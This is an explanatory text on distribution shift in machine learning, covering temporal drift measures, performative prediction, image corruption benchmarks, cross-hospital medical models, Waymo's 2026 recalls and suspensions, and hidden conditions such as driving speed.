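Recorded data may also change because people collect it differently. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examined three large collections of web text and found the sharpest yearly change in subject matter in 2017. That year Common Crawl, the project that gathers the pages, widened its coverage, and the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

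Not every change harms a model. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) tested 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of the 428 features had shifted between the earlier and later halves of the data. Accuracy did not consistently decline, however, so Dasari rejected the data as unsuitable for studying drift.

### Feedback from the model's own decisions

A model can cause the shift that later affects it, as with the hypothetical lender whose applicants switched to Oxford shoes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's main example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it estimates that they are likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

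Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people act on that model's predictions. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is an input together with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data distribution, whereas in ordinary training the distribution is fixed.

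Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that carries a visible mark x, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, but the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, so the prediction shifts the outcome by an amount that depends on ε. Take μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and a coin marked +1. Before anyone publishes a prediction, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a model trained on those tosses predicts 70%. Publishing that prediction raises the true probability to 74%. A retrained model predicts 74%, which raises the true probability to 74.8%, and further retraining moves both numbers toward 75%.

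At 75% the model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, but it does not minimise performative risk. With squared error as the loss, its risk is 0.1875. A model that predicts 83.3% has a lower risk of 0.1833, even though the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time, because the higher prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. A developer who minimises performative risk may therefore produce a model that is less accurate about the probabilities but has more influence over the outcome.

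In this example the stable and optimal models are close, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they can be far apart. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and small changes in θ cause only small enough changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not cover it directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by making the data depend on the network's predictions rather than its parameters.

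A model's predictions can change its later inputs or the right answers for them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes a triage system that changes when patients arrive at a hospital. This is covariate shift, because the relation between symptoms and illness stays the same. A model that predicts readmission can cause concept shift. If doctors give extra care to patients with a high predicted risk, some of those patients no longer return, and the same patient record then leads to a different outcome.

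Feedback can also make wrong predictions look right. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If a high estimate leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the estimate. The prediction would then appear correct in the hospital's records, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal the problem.

### The temporal drift matrix

Researchers can measure how model performance changes over time by dividing dated examples into periods and testing each model on every period. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti arrange the scores in a temporal drift matrix M, where M_ij is the score of a model trained on all data up to and including period i and tested on period j. They set aside 30% of the examples in each period for testing.

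Here is an invented matrix for three periods, with accuracy in per cent:

| Trained through | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 95 | 86 | 70 |
| Period 2 | 94 | 90 | 75 |
| Period 3 | 93 | 91 | 79 |

Three numbers summarise it:

- The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal, where the test period is the last training period: (95 + 90 + 79)/3 = 88.
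- The future score is the average of the entries to the right of the diagonal, where the test period comes after training: (86 + 70 + 75)/3 = 77.
- The decay is the in-distribution score minus the future score: 88 − 77 = 11 points.

When a lower score is better, as with prediction error, the subtraction is reversed, so a positive decay always means that performance got worse. The entries to the left of the diagonal show whether a model still handles older data, but none of the three numbers includes them.

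### Portraits, reviews and abstracts

Holzinger and Colletti applied this method to three collections. The first contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to tell male from female students. The researchers trained four families of image networks in three sizes each. Multilayer perceptrons treat the image as a list of numbers, with no information about which pixels are neighbours. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they detect local patterns wherever they occur. Residual networks are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, and vision Transformers compare patches of the image with one another. The researchers also tested nine encoders, large networks that other developers had already trained on other images. They froze these encoders and trained only a final layer.

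The second collection is a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. The model predicts the star rating from the text, and the score is the squared error, averaged so that each rating counts equally. The third collection consists of titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2025 from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. The model assigns papers to seven subject areas. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random paper from a subject above a random paper from outside that subject, averaged over the subjects.

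| Collection and model | In-distribution | Future | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, large convolutional network | 92.8% | 79.0% | 13.7 |
| Portraits, small plain network | 69.3% | 62.3% | 7.1 |
| Reviews, small recurrent network (error) | 0.680 | 0.797 | 0.116 |
| Reviews, small network that ignores word order (error) | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 |
| Abstracts, medium Transformer | 97.9% | 95.1% | 2.8 |
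| Abstracts, small network that ignores word order | 97.3% | 93.9% | 3.4 |

On the portraits, the frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points. On the reviews, recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, had the largest decay, up to 0.128, and the frozen encoder DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest, at 0.043. On the abstracts, each family of trained networks lost about three points.

Holzinger and Colletti attribute the pattern to inductive bias, the assumptions built into a network's design. A convolutional network is good at finding small, telling details, which raises its accuracy on the years it was trained on. They argue that these details are the most specific to those years and the first to lose their meaning. They support this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. When they extended training from 1950 to 1970, the convolutional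 network's map narrowed to two spots at the eyes, while the plain network's map stayed spread over the whole picture. They argue that no design had an advantage to lose on the abstracts, because all the trained networks started from the output of the same pretrained text encoder, which already captured a paper's topic.

The results only partly support this explanation. Measuring decay in percentage points favours weak models, because a score that starts near the 50% expected from guessing can't fall far. The large convolutional network lost about 32% of its advantage over guessing, compared with about 37% for the small plain network and 50% for DINOv3-S, the frozen encoder with the smallest decay in percentage points. The large convolutional network lost more points than almost any other model, but it still had the highest future score of all 21, so on average it would have been the best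 choice for a school archive sorting later portraits.

Most recurrent and Transformer models also had a lower future error on the reviews than the networks that ignored word order. Recurrent networks did worse only when their training data ended very early. When trained on the first half of 2014 alone, they had an average future error of 1.101, compared with 0.993 for the networks that ignored word order. When the training data ran through the first half of 2017, their average was 0.794, compared with 0.817.

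Size also complicates the explanation. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the network families by size. Among the smallest portrait networks, which have fairly similar numbers of parameters, the convolutional one lost 12.3 points and the plain one lost 7.1, as the explanation predicts. But the medium plain network lost 12.7 points, more than the small convolutional one, despite having no built-in assumptions about image structure. The study is descriptive, and it did not isolate the details that lost their meaning or include formal significance tests.

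Another problem is that the frozen encoders may have been trained on material from the years treated as the future. The text encoder behind the trained models dates from 2019, so a model "trained through 2000" on the abstracts starts with an encoder already trained on vocabulary that appeared much later. This probably makes the model's decay look smaller than it would have been for a developer in 2000.

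### Slow adaptation or harder data

The decay compares scores on different periods, so it can be positive simply because later examples are harder. In the invented matrix, even the model trained through period 3 scores only 79% on that period, so the earlier models' scores of 70% and 75% are just 9 and 4 points lower. Subtracting each future score from the diagonal score for the same test period gives losses of 4, 9 and 4 points. These average 5.7 points, about half the original decay of 11.

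Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that researchers often mistake harder data for a failure to adapt. They divide where the calculation above subtracts. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained on data from time t, their basic measure is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

A value of 1 means that the old model does as well as one trained on data from the test period, and they cap higher values at 1. They build two more measures on this ratio. The temporal adaptation score is the old model's average accuracy over the next few periods divided by the average accuracy of the models trained on those periods. The stability horizon is the longest time after training at which g is still at or above a chosen threshold. For the model trained on period 1 in the invented matrix, g is 0.96 in period 2 and 0.89 in period 3. Its adaptation score is 78/84.5,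 or 0.92, and with a threshold of 0.9 its stability horizon is one period.

Iovine and colleagues applied these measures to the same school portraits. Around 1970, one method scored about 99% on portraits from its training period and 77% on later ones. Its adaptation score was about 90%, so freshly trained models must have averaged about 86% on the later portraits. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 were lost because the later portraits were harder and 9 because the model was out of date. In *Drift Happens*, 18 of the 21 models trained through 1978 did better on later years than on 1978 itself, which also suggests that difficulty varies from year to year.

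However, a real delay in adaptation remains. In the worst years, adaptation scores for the seven methods that Iovine and colleagues tested on the portraits fell to between 61% and 89%. When the task was to identify land use in satellite images, average scores ranged from 43% to 80%. The ratio may also make old models look better than they are, because a fresh model can score poorly simply from having too few training examples from its period, which lowers the standard of comparison.

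Their third measure, the drift horizon, adds up the differences between a model's later accuracy and its original accuracy, beyond a small tolerance, until the total passes a threshold. It does not separate the two causes, because harder data can also trigger it. Even an improvement in accuracy can. Most methods had a drift horizon of about six years on the satellite images, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit on adaptation. But the tests covered only six years ahead, and the researchers recorded a seven for any model that never crossed the threshold, which accounts for eight of one method's ten values.

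In the earlier benchmark by Yao and colleagues, scores fell from 98.0% on past data to 79.5% on future data for the portraits, and from 73.0% to 61.3% for predicting hospital readmission. None of the 13 training methods they compared was consistently better than ordinary training. They chose the dividing date for each dataset to give the largest gap, so an arbitrary date would give a smaller drop.

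Yao and colleagues also checked whether the later examples were harder, by adding training data from the later years. On the portraits, this raised accuracy on the later years from 82.0% to 94.6%, which suggests that most of the loss came from missing recent data, though the extra examples may have helped for other reasons. On readmission, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 57.2%. They concluded that difficulty did not cause the gaps, but their readmission result does not support this.

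The clearest evidence that models really do go out of date comes from Thomas and colleagues. They trained a separate small language model on each year of web text and measured its excess loss,

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. The subtraction removes the difficulty of the test year. In all three collections the excess loss still grew steadily with the distance between the years, and it was larger when a model trained on the past met the future than the other way round. For clinical models, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a "newborn" model from the same calendar year as the test data.

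A change in raw scores alone does not show that a model has aged. Thomas and colleagues also tested two fixed GPT-5.6 models on questions from different years. The models scored lower on questions from later years in a task about scientific citations, but higher in one about news articles.

### What retraining repairs and what it cannot anticipate

Retraining on recent, correctly labelled data can correct for all four forms of shift, because the data reflects the new inputs, frequencies, answers and classes. How well it works depends on how the developer handles the old data. Suppose a developer has five years of examples when the right answer to some inputs changes. If the developer retrains on all the data a month later, only one of the 61 months of data reflects the new answer, and training will favour the old one unless the model also receives the date.

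Developers can reduce the influence of old data by using only a recent window or by giving older examples less weight. If each example has 1% less weight than the next newer one, the examples that follow a sudden change make up half of the total weight after about 69 of them have arrived. Under steady drift, however, the model always lags behind. A model that averages the last twelve months stays effectively about six months out of date, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* derives the same kind of constant lag for fading weights. Both methods also have a drawback when old patterns return. For example, a model trained only on the last six months has no data from the previous winter when the next one begins.

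Developers often reserve their newest examples as validation data, which they use to choose between versions of a model. This keeps those examples out of training. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) studied networks that make predictions from tables of data. They found that reserving a random sample instead improved accuracy on later data, although the results varied more between runs. They also found that seasonal patterns and trends visible in the raw data faded in the networks' deeper layers. Adding the date to the input, encoded as a trend and a set of repeating waves, improved the predictions. This can help with a change that follows the calendar, but not with a sudden break.

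Retraining also takes time, and the old model stays in use until the new one is ready. Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by rising errors. In simulations with a limited number of retrainings, accuracy was higher with the fixed schedule, by 8.6 points after sudden drift and by 9.8 to 16.0 points after gradual drift. One trigger used most of its retrainings on random noise before the drift began, and another failed to detect gradual drift. Triggered retraining did better only when two patterns alternated. If the model instead learned a little from every new example, none of the schedules made a practical difference.

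Dasari's simple linear model received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. In practice, the answers often arrive late. A hospital that predicts readmission within 15 days has to wait 15 days to learn whether a prediction was right, and a lender may wait years to see whether a loan is repaid. Until then, neither a trigger based on errors nor a retrained model can reflect the newest cases.

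Feedback can make retraining counterproductive. Suppose the readmission model correctly identifies a group of high-risk patients, and extra care keeps them out of hospital. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes without recording who received the care, the new model will classify such patients as low-risk. The hospital may then stop the extra care, and the patients will start being readmitted.

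## Shift between places, sensors and surroundings

A model can also fail on its first day of use if its developers collected the training data somewhere else. A network that finds tumours on slides from one laboratory may do much worse on slides that another laboratory prepared the same week. Either the sensor or the scene in front of it may differ, and a new site often changes both.

### Causes of environmental shift

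Hodge and colleagues list four causes of covariate shift in autonomous systems, including changes in the surroundings and faults in the hardware or software around the model. The surroundings change when, for example, there is more rain or fog than the designers expected. A hardware fault can be a worn mounting that lets a camera vibrate. A software fault can be a module that reports the temperature in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit, so that a mild 20 °C reaches the model as 20 °F, which is below freezing.

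A system may also move to a new operating domain, like the American car exported to Britain, where the road layout, the weather and the other vehicles are all different. The remaining cause is sampling bias, which can occur without any change in the world. Some conditions, such as driving through flood water, are too expensive or too dangerous to record, so the training data contain too few examples of them from the start.

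The surroundings can change within a single journey, for example when a car takes a tunnel because the bridge on its planned route is closed. Hodge and colleagues also mention a camera mounted at a new angle, which shows objects in orientations that were rare in training. They class this as semantic shift, but under the definitions used here it is covariate shift if the objects' correct labels stay the same.

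### From fog to a wrong answer

Fog scatters light from objects on its way to the camera and adds its own pale light. A standard approximation for the brightness of a pixel is

I = tJ + (1 − t)A, with t = e^(−βd)

J is the brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. The fraction t of the object's light that reaches the camera shrinks with distance.

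Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the wall behind it has a brightness of 0.6. With t = 0.5 and A = 0.9, the coat becomes 0.55 and the wall 0.75. Both are brighter, but the difference between them has halved from 0.4 to 0.2.

In an invented network with only two units in its first layer, one unit detects edges by subtracting the coat pixel from the wall pixel, adding a constant of −0.25 and applying ReLU. In clear air its output is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. Fog halves the contrast, so the sum becomes 0.2 − 0.25, which is negative, so the output is zero and the unit no longer detects the edge. The other unit detects brightness by adding the two pixels and a constant of −1. Its output is zero in clear air and 0.3 in fog.

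The last layer combines the two outputs. Let the logit for "pedestrian" exceed the logit for "no pedestrian" by

s = 20 × edge − 5 × brightness

Training could produce the negative weight because very bright patches usually showed empty sky. In clear air s = 3, and softmax gives a 95% probability of a pedestrian. In fog s = −1.5, so the network predicts "no pedestrian" with 82% confidence. At twice the distance, t falls to 0.25 and confidence in the wrong prediction rises to 94%.

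Real networks have thousands of such units, and their confidence may not rise this way. But the example shows that a smooth change in the pixels can switch some units off and others on, so later layers receive combinations of active units that were rare in training.

If t and A were known and the same everywhere, a program could reverse the formula and recover the clear image. But the camera's noise does not shrink with the contrast. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between coat and wall is eight times that in clear air, four times in this fog and twice at double the distance. So some of the network's errors in fog come from weights fitted to clear images, and others from a signal that is weaker relative to the noise.

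### Simulated corruptions in ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) measured such effects in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, fog, low contrast and heavy JPEG compression. They intended the resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, only for testing and asked other researchers not to train on its corruptions.

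Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a network's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the same corruption. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, in per cent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network from 2015, scored 76.7. Its absolute error rate rose from 24% on clean images to about 61% on corrupted ones. The rate was about 32% for changes in brightness, 54% for fog and 77% for one type of noise. AlexNet's error rose from 43% to 79%. ResNet-50 was more accurate on both kinds of image, but it lost about as many points as AlexNet, so three years of progress on clean images had done little to reduce the accuracy lost to corruption.

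Part of that damage comes from the scale of the signals inside the network. ResNet-50 rescales the output of each filter using averages saved from the training images, and these averages are wrong for foggy or noisy images. *Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak, Eck and colleagues, 2020) reports that recalculating them from corrupted images lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 62.2, without labels or changes to the learned weights. An operator can use this method only after collecting some images from the new conditions.

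Current vision models do far better. Siméoni, Vo, Seitzer and colleagues (2025) report a mean corruption error of about 20 for *DINOv3*, a model with seven billion parameters that they trained on roughly 1.7 billion images. They kept the model fixed and trained only a final layer on ImageNet. A collection of that size probably includes many blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C differs less from DINOv3's training data than from ResNet-50's. The lower error therefore does not show that DINOv3 would perform equally well on inputs unlike its training data.

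The simulated fog also differs from real fog. ImageNet photographs have no distance data, so the benchmark overlays a randomly generated cloudy pattern and cannot make far objects fade more than near ones. It also omits other effects of real fog, such as scattered light from headlights and drivers slowing down.

### New hospitals and new cameras

Koh, Sagawa, Marklund and colleagues (2021) collected real-world shifts in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets. In one dataset, the model must decide whether the centre of a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The patches come from five Dutch hospitals. The researchers trained on three hospitals, used a fourth to choose between versions of the model, and tested on the fifth, whose slides looked the most different. Half the patches show tumour, so a change in how often tumour appears cannot explain the results.

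Accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, which probably explains much of the drop in accuracy. But each hospital contributed only ten slides, so differences between a few patients may also have contributed.

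Another WILDS dataset consists of about 200,000 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one place, so a network trains on the same trees and lighting thousands of times. The test images came from cameras not used in training. Accuracy fell by only four points, but the F1 score, which combines missed animals and false alarms, fell by 16 when averaged over species. Most images are empty or show common species, so overall accuracy barely reflects the losses on rare animals. The mix of species also differs from camera to camera, so this task combines covariate and label shift.

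In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley, Liu and colleagues found a similar combination in chest X-rays. They trained a network on images from two American hospital systems and tested it on a third. They measured its performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

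| Task | Measure | Familiar sites | New site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in tissue patches | accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Species in camera photographs | accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Species in camera photographs | F1, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | AUROC | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The score of 0.931 on familiar hospitals was misleading. In one of the two hospital systems used for training, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and in the other about 1% did. Ranking patients only by which system they came from would have given an AUROC of 0.861, and a network could tell the systems apart almost perfectly from the images. Part of the score may therefore have come from recognising the hospital rather than detecting pneumonia, and that would not help at a third hospital.

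### Scanners, stains and current medical models

The problem persists in larger medical models. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten models that turn tissue images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. For each image, they found the images with the most similar numbers. They then divided how many of these showed the same kind of tissue from another medical centre by how many showed a different kind from the same centre. A ratio above one means that the kind of tissue affects the numbers more than the medical centre does. Only one of the ten models scored above one, and only slightly.

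When classifiers built on these models chose the wrong cancer type, the mistake could often be traced to images of that type from the same medical centre. The models had been trained on slides from many centres, but that training did not require them to discard the colour and texture that identify a laboratory.

Some training methods try to enforce this directly. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine* that compared six of them. The researchers repeatedly left one group of scans out of training and tested on it. When grading how aggressive a prostate cancer is from MRI scans, models trained the ordinary way had an average AUROC of 0.613 on the left-out groups, while those trained with Fish, the best method, had 0.678. Fish favours changes to the weights that reduce the loss on several groups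 at once over changes that help only one.

The improvement was statistically significant, and the methods also helped with judging breast density from mammograms. But 0.678 is still closer to guessing than to perfect ranking, and Yesil reports that performance remained worse than on familiar scanners. Scans from different institutions can also come from different kinds of patients, so isolating the scanner's effect requires images of the same patients, or the same tissue, from several machines.

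### What broader data and simulated corruptions improve

The most direct remedy is to collect training data from the missing conditions. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave, Shankar and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Most techniques for making networks robust gave no benefit on natural shifts, such as photographs from a new source. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases, though much of the drop in accuracy remained.

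When real examples are scarce, developers can alter the images they have and keep the labels, which is called data augmentation. Hendrycks, Basart, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, combined two such methods. One mixes several randomly altered copies of an image, and the other passes the image through a second network with deliberately distorted weights. Together the methods reduced the mean corruption error of ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 53.6, although neither used the corruptions in the test. They helped with changes in texture and fine detail, but not with some other shifts. These included photographs from different countries, since altering an image does not show a network what a shop looks like in another country.

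Augmentation works better when developers know what will change. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2023) randomly varied the stain colours in the tissue patches. For the wildlife photos, they cut out animals and pasted them onto empty backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species. This weakened the link between an animal and one clearing, but kept the useful information that some species live in forests and others on grassland. Across three datasets, such methods improved on the best earlier results by 3.2 to 15.2 points.

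Robustness to one corruption often does not extend to another, even when the two look alike. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Temme, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted images. The networks outperformed people on the exact distortion they were trained on but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not help with noise that changes every pixel by a random amount, although the two look similar to people.

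Training on one corruption can even make a network less accurate on another. Yin, Lopes, Shlens and colleagues (2019) explain this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by separating an image into fine detail and broad variations in brightness. Random noise mostly disturbs the fine detail, so a network trained on noisy images comes to rely on the broad variations, which fog and low contrast disturb. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, training on images altered to mislead the network also reduced accuracy at the most severe loss of contrast, from about 86% to 55%.

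The earlier fog example helps explain this conflict. Fog reduced the difference between coat and wall to 0.2, and to 0.1 at twice the distance. A network trained on very noisy images learns to ignore differences that small, because in those images they are usually noise.

A good score on ImageNet-C can therefore be partly due to training alterations that resemble the test corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) generated new corruptions unlike those in the benchmark and found that several recent augmentation methods gave much less protection against them. Augmentation also relies on the label staying correct after the image is altered. If simulated fog hides a pedestrian completely, keeping the label "pedestrian" trains the network to guess.

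### Waymo and the closed freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled 3,871 of its automated driving systems in June 2026 because the cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. These details come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator.

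The form lists thirteen events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones that road authorities had planned. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes the defect to the system giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway dangers "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

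The words "and/or" leave it unclear whether this was an out-of-distribution failure. A car that does not recognise a closure may have met signs or cones in an arrangement that was rare in its training data. But a car that recognises the closure and still drives in, because it gives more weight to avoiding another hazard, has a problem in how it chooses between dangers. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank and did not mention training data. Neither the company nor the regulator has described the events as a network's response to OOD inputs, so that description is an interpretation.

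Waymo's remedy addressed both possibilities, so it does not settle the question. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) clarified in a correction that a recall of this kind does not take cars off the road. Waymo restricted freeway driving but continued on surface streets, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

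*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 despite the earlier corrections, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were forming a blockade. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The new software may have failed on layouts unlike those Waymo had prepared for, or it may never have fixed the original fault.

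### Waymo and the flooded streets

A week later, on 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco and Waymo suspended its service throughout the Bay Area. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents based on press reports, Waymo had tracked the storm and already reduced the number of cars on the road. The entry gives no technical cause.

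An earlier flood is better documented. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), also filed by Waymo, the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. This defect, that a car might slow down but not stop, led to a recall of 3,791 systems. At least in this case, the sensors and networks detected the hazard but the car responded wrongly, so an unfamiliar image is a poor explanation. The situation as a whole may still have been rare in training.

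In November at least one car made nearly the opposite mistake. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. Waymo may have made its cars more cautious after April, but no published account establishes this. The two events show that a simple rule to stop for water is not enough, because the car also has to judge whether it can drive through the water and whether stopping would create a different problem.

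Waymo's first remedy in April was to restrict where and when its cars could drive. It used weather controls and altered maps to keep them out of conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This put such flooded roads outside the operational design domain, but the driving software was unchanged, so the networks were no better at handling them. Despite these restrictions, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May, and Waymo halted service there and in three Texas cities, as reported in TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo had already paused service in San Antonio.

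Waymo stopped its cars before the next Bay Area storm. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November, and that Waymo cited forecasts of severe rain, unusually high tides and official safety advice. An operator can take this precaution without knowing how the networks would respond to flood water. But it only works for changes that someone can forecast, such as a storm that is still days away, and not for a police blockade that may form in minutes.

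## Shift in the conditions that determine the right answer

The right answer can change even when the input looks entirely familiar, unlike with fog or a new camera, which change the input itself. This happens when the answer depends on a condition c that the input does not fully reveal. The condition may be the patient's age group, as a heart rate of 130 is normal in a newborn but a warning sign in a resting adult. It may be a local rule, such as whether drivers may turn right at a red light, or the purpose of the task, since a summary that suits a manager may leave out what a lawyer needs. *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift* (Roosild, 2022) gives the example of a ball rolling into the road. A car should slow down for it in a residential street, where someone may run after it, but braking suddenly for it on a highway would be dangerous.

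### How a hidden condition changes P(y|x)

The probability of an answer y for an input x is an average over the possible conditions:

P(y|x) = Σ_c P(y|x, c) P(c|x)

P(y|x, c) is the probability of the answer y given the input x and the condition c, and P(c|x) is how common each condition is among cases with that input. If P(c|x) changes, P(y|x) usually changes too, which is concept shift, even if every P(y|x, c) stays the same. This shift does not happen if the input fully reveals c, or if the right answer is the same under every condition.

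Suppose a driving network receives a single video frame and has to decide whether to make a sharp steering correction. The correction is right with probability 0.9 at high speed and 0.2 at low speed, and the frame looks the same at both. If high speed makes up 10% of the training data, the correction is right with probability

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27

The best model therefore declines the correction and is right in 73% of cases. If high speed makes up 90% of cases in use, the probability becomes

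0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83

The same model still declines, and is now wrong 83% of the time. No other model that receives only the frame could have done better on the training data. The model's confidence doesn't reveal the errors either, because a network whose confidence matched its training accuracy would still be 73% confident.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) analyses hidden confounders, which are conditions that affect both the inputs and the answers. When such a condition becomes more or less common, covariate, label and concept shift can occur together.

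The term "conditional shift" can refer to a change in conditions like these, but some researchers use it as another name for concept shift, as Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) do in *Beyond Reweighting*. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, uses it for a change in P(x|y) while the class proportions stay fixed. For example, a new scanner might change how tumours look but not how many patients have them.

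### Driving speed and computing delay

Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste studied this problem in *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance* (2024), using one-tenth-scale cars steered by neural networks. Each network chose the steering angle from either a single camera frame or three consecutive frames. The researchers recorded laps of a 17-metre track at about 0.7 and 1.1 metres per second, and trained separate networks on the slow and fast recordings.

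The researchers expected a new speed to cause two problems. A faster car has to start turning earlier, so the right steering for the same view changes. They call this "task shift". The car also travels farther between frames, so a network that receives three frames gets an unfamiliar input.

They measured the average steering error on recordings, then let each network drive and counted collisions with the walls:

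| Network | Error at familiar speed | Error at new speed | Collisions at familiar speed | Collisions at new speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, trained on slow laps | 0.0232 | 0.0473 | 0 | 10 |
| One frame, trained on fast laps | 0.0237 | 0.0266 | 2 | 16 |
| Three frames, trained on slow laps | 0.0888 | 0.1298 | 0 | 20 |
| Three frames, trained on fast laps | 0.0612 | 0.0614 | 8 | 19 |

Networks trained on slow laps turned too late at high speed and hit the outside wall. Those trained on fast laps cut the corners at low speed and hit the inside wall. Tampuu and colleagues report the collisions per ten laps, but Roosild reports the same numbers as totals for two ten-lap trials. Roosild's version is more plausible because the researcher moved the car to the start of a new lap after each crash, which would make 20 crashes in ten laps hard to explain.

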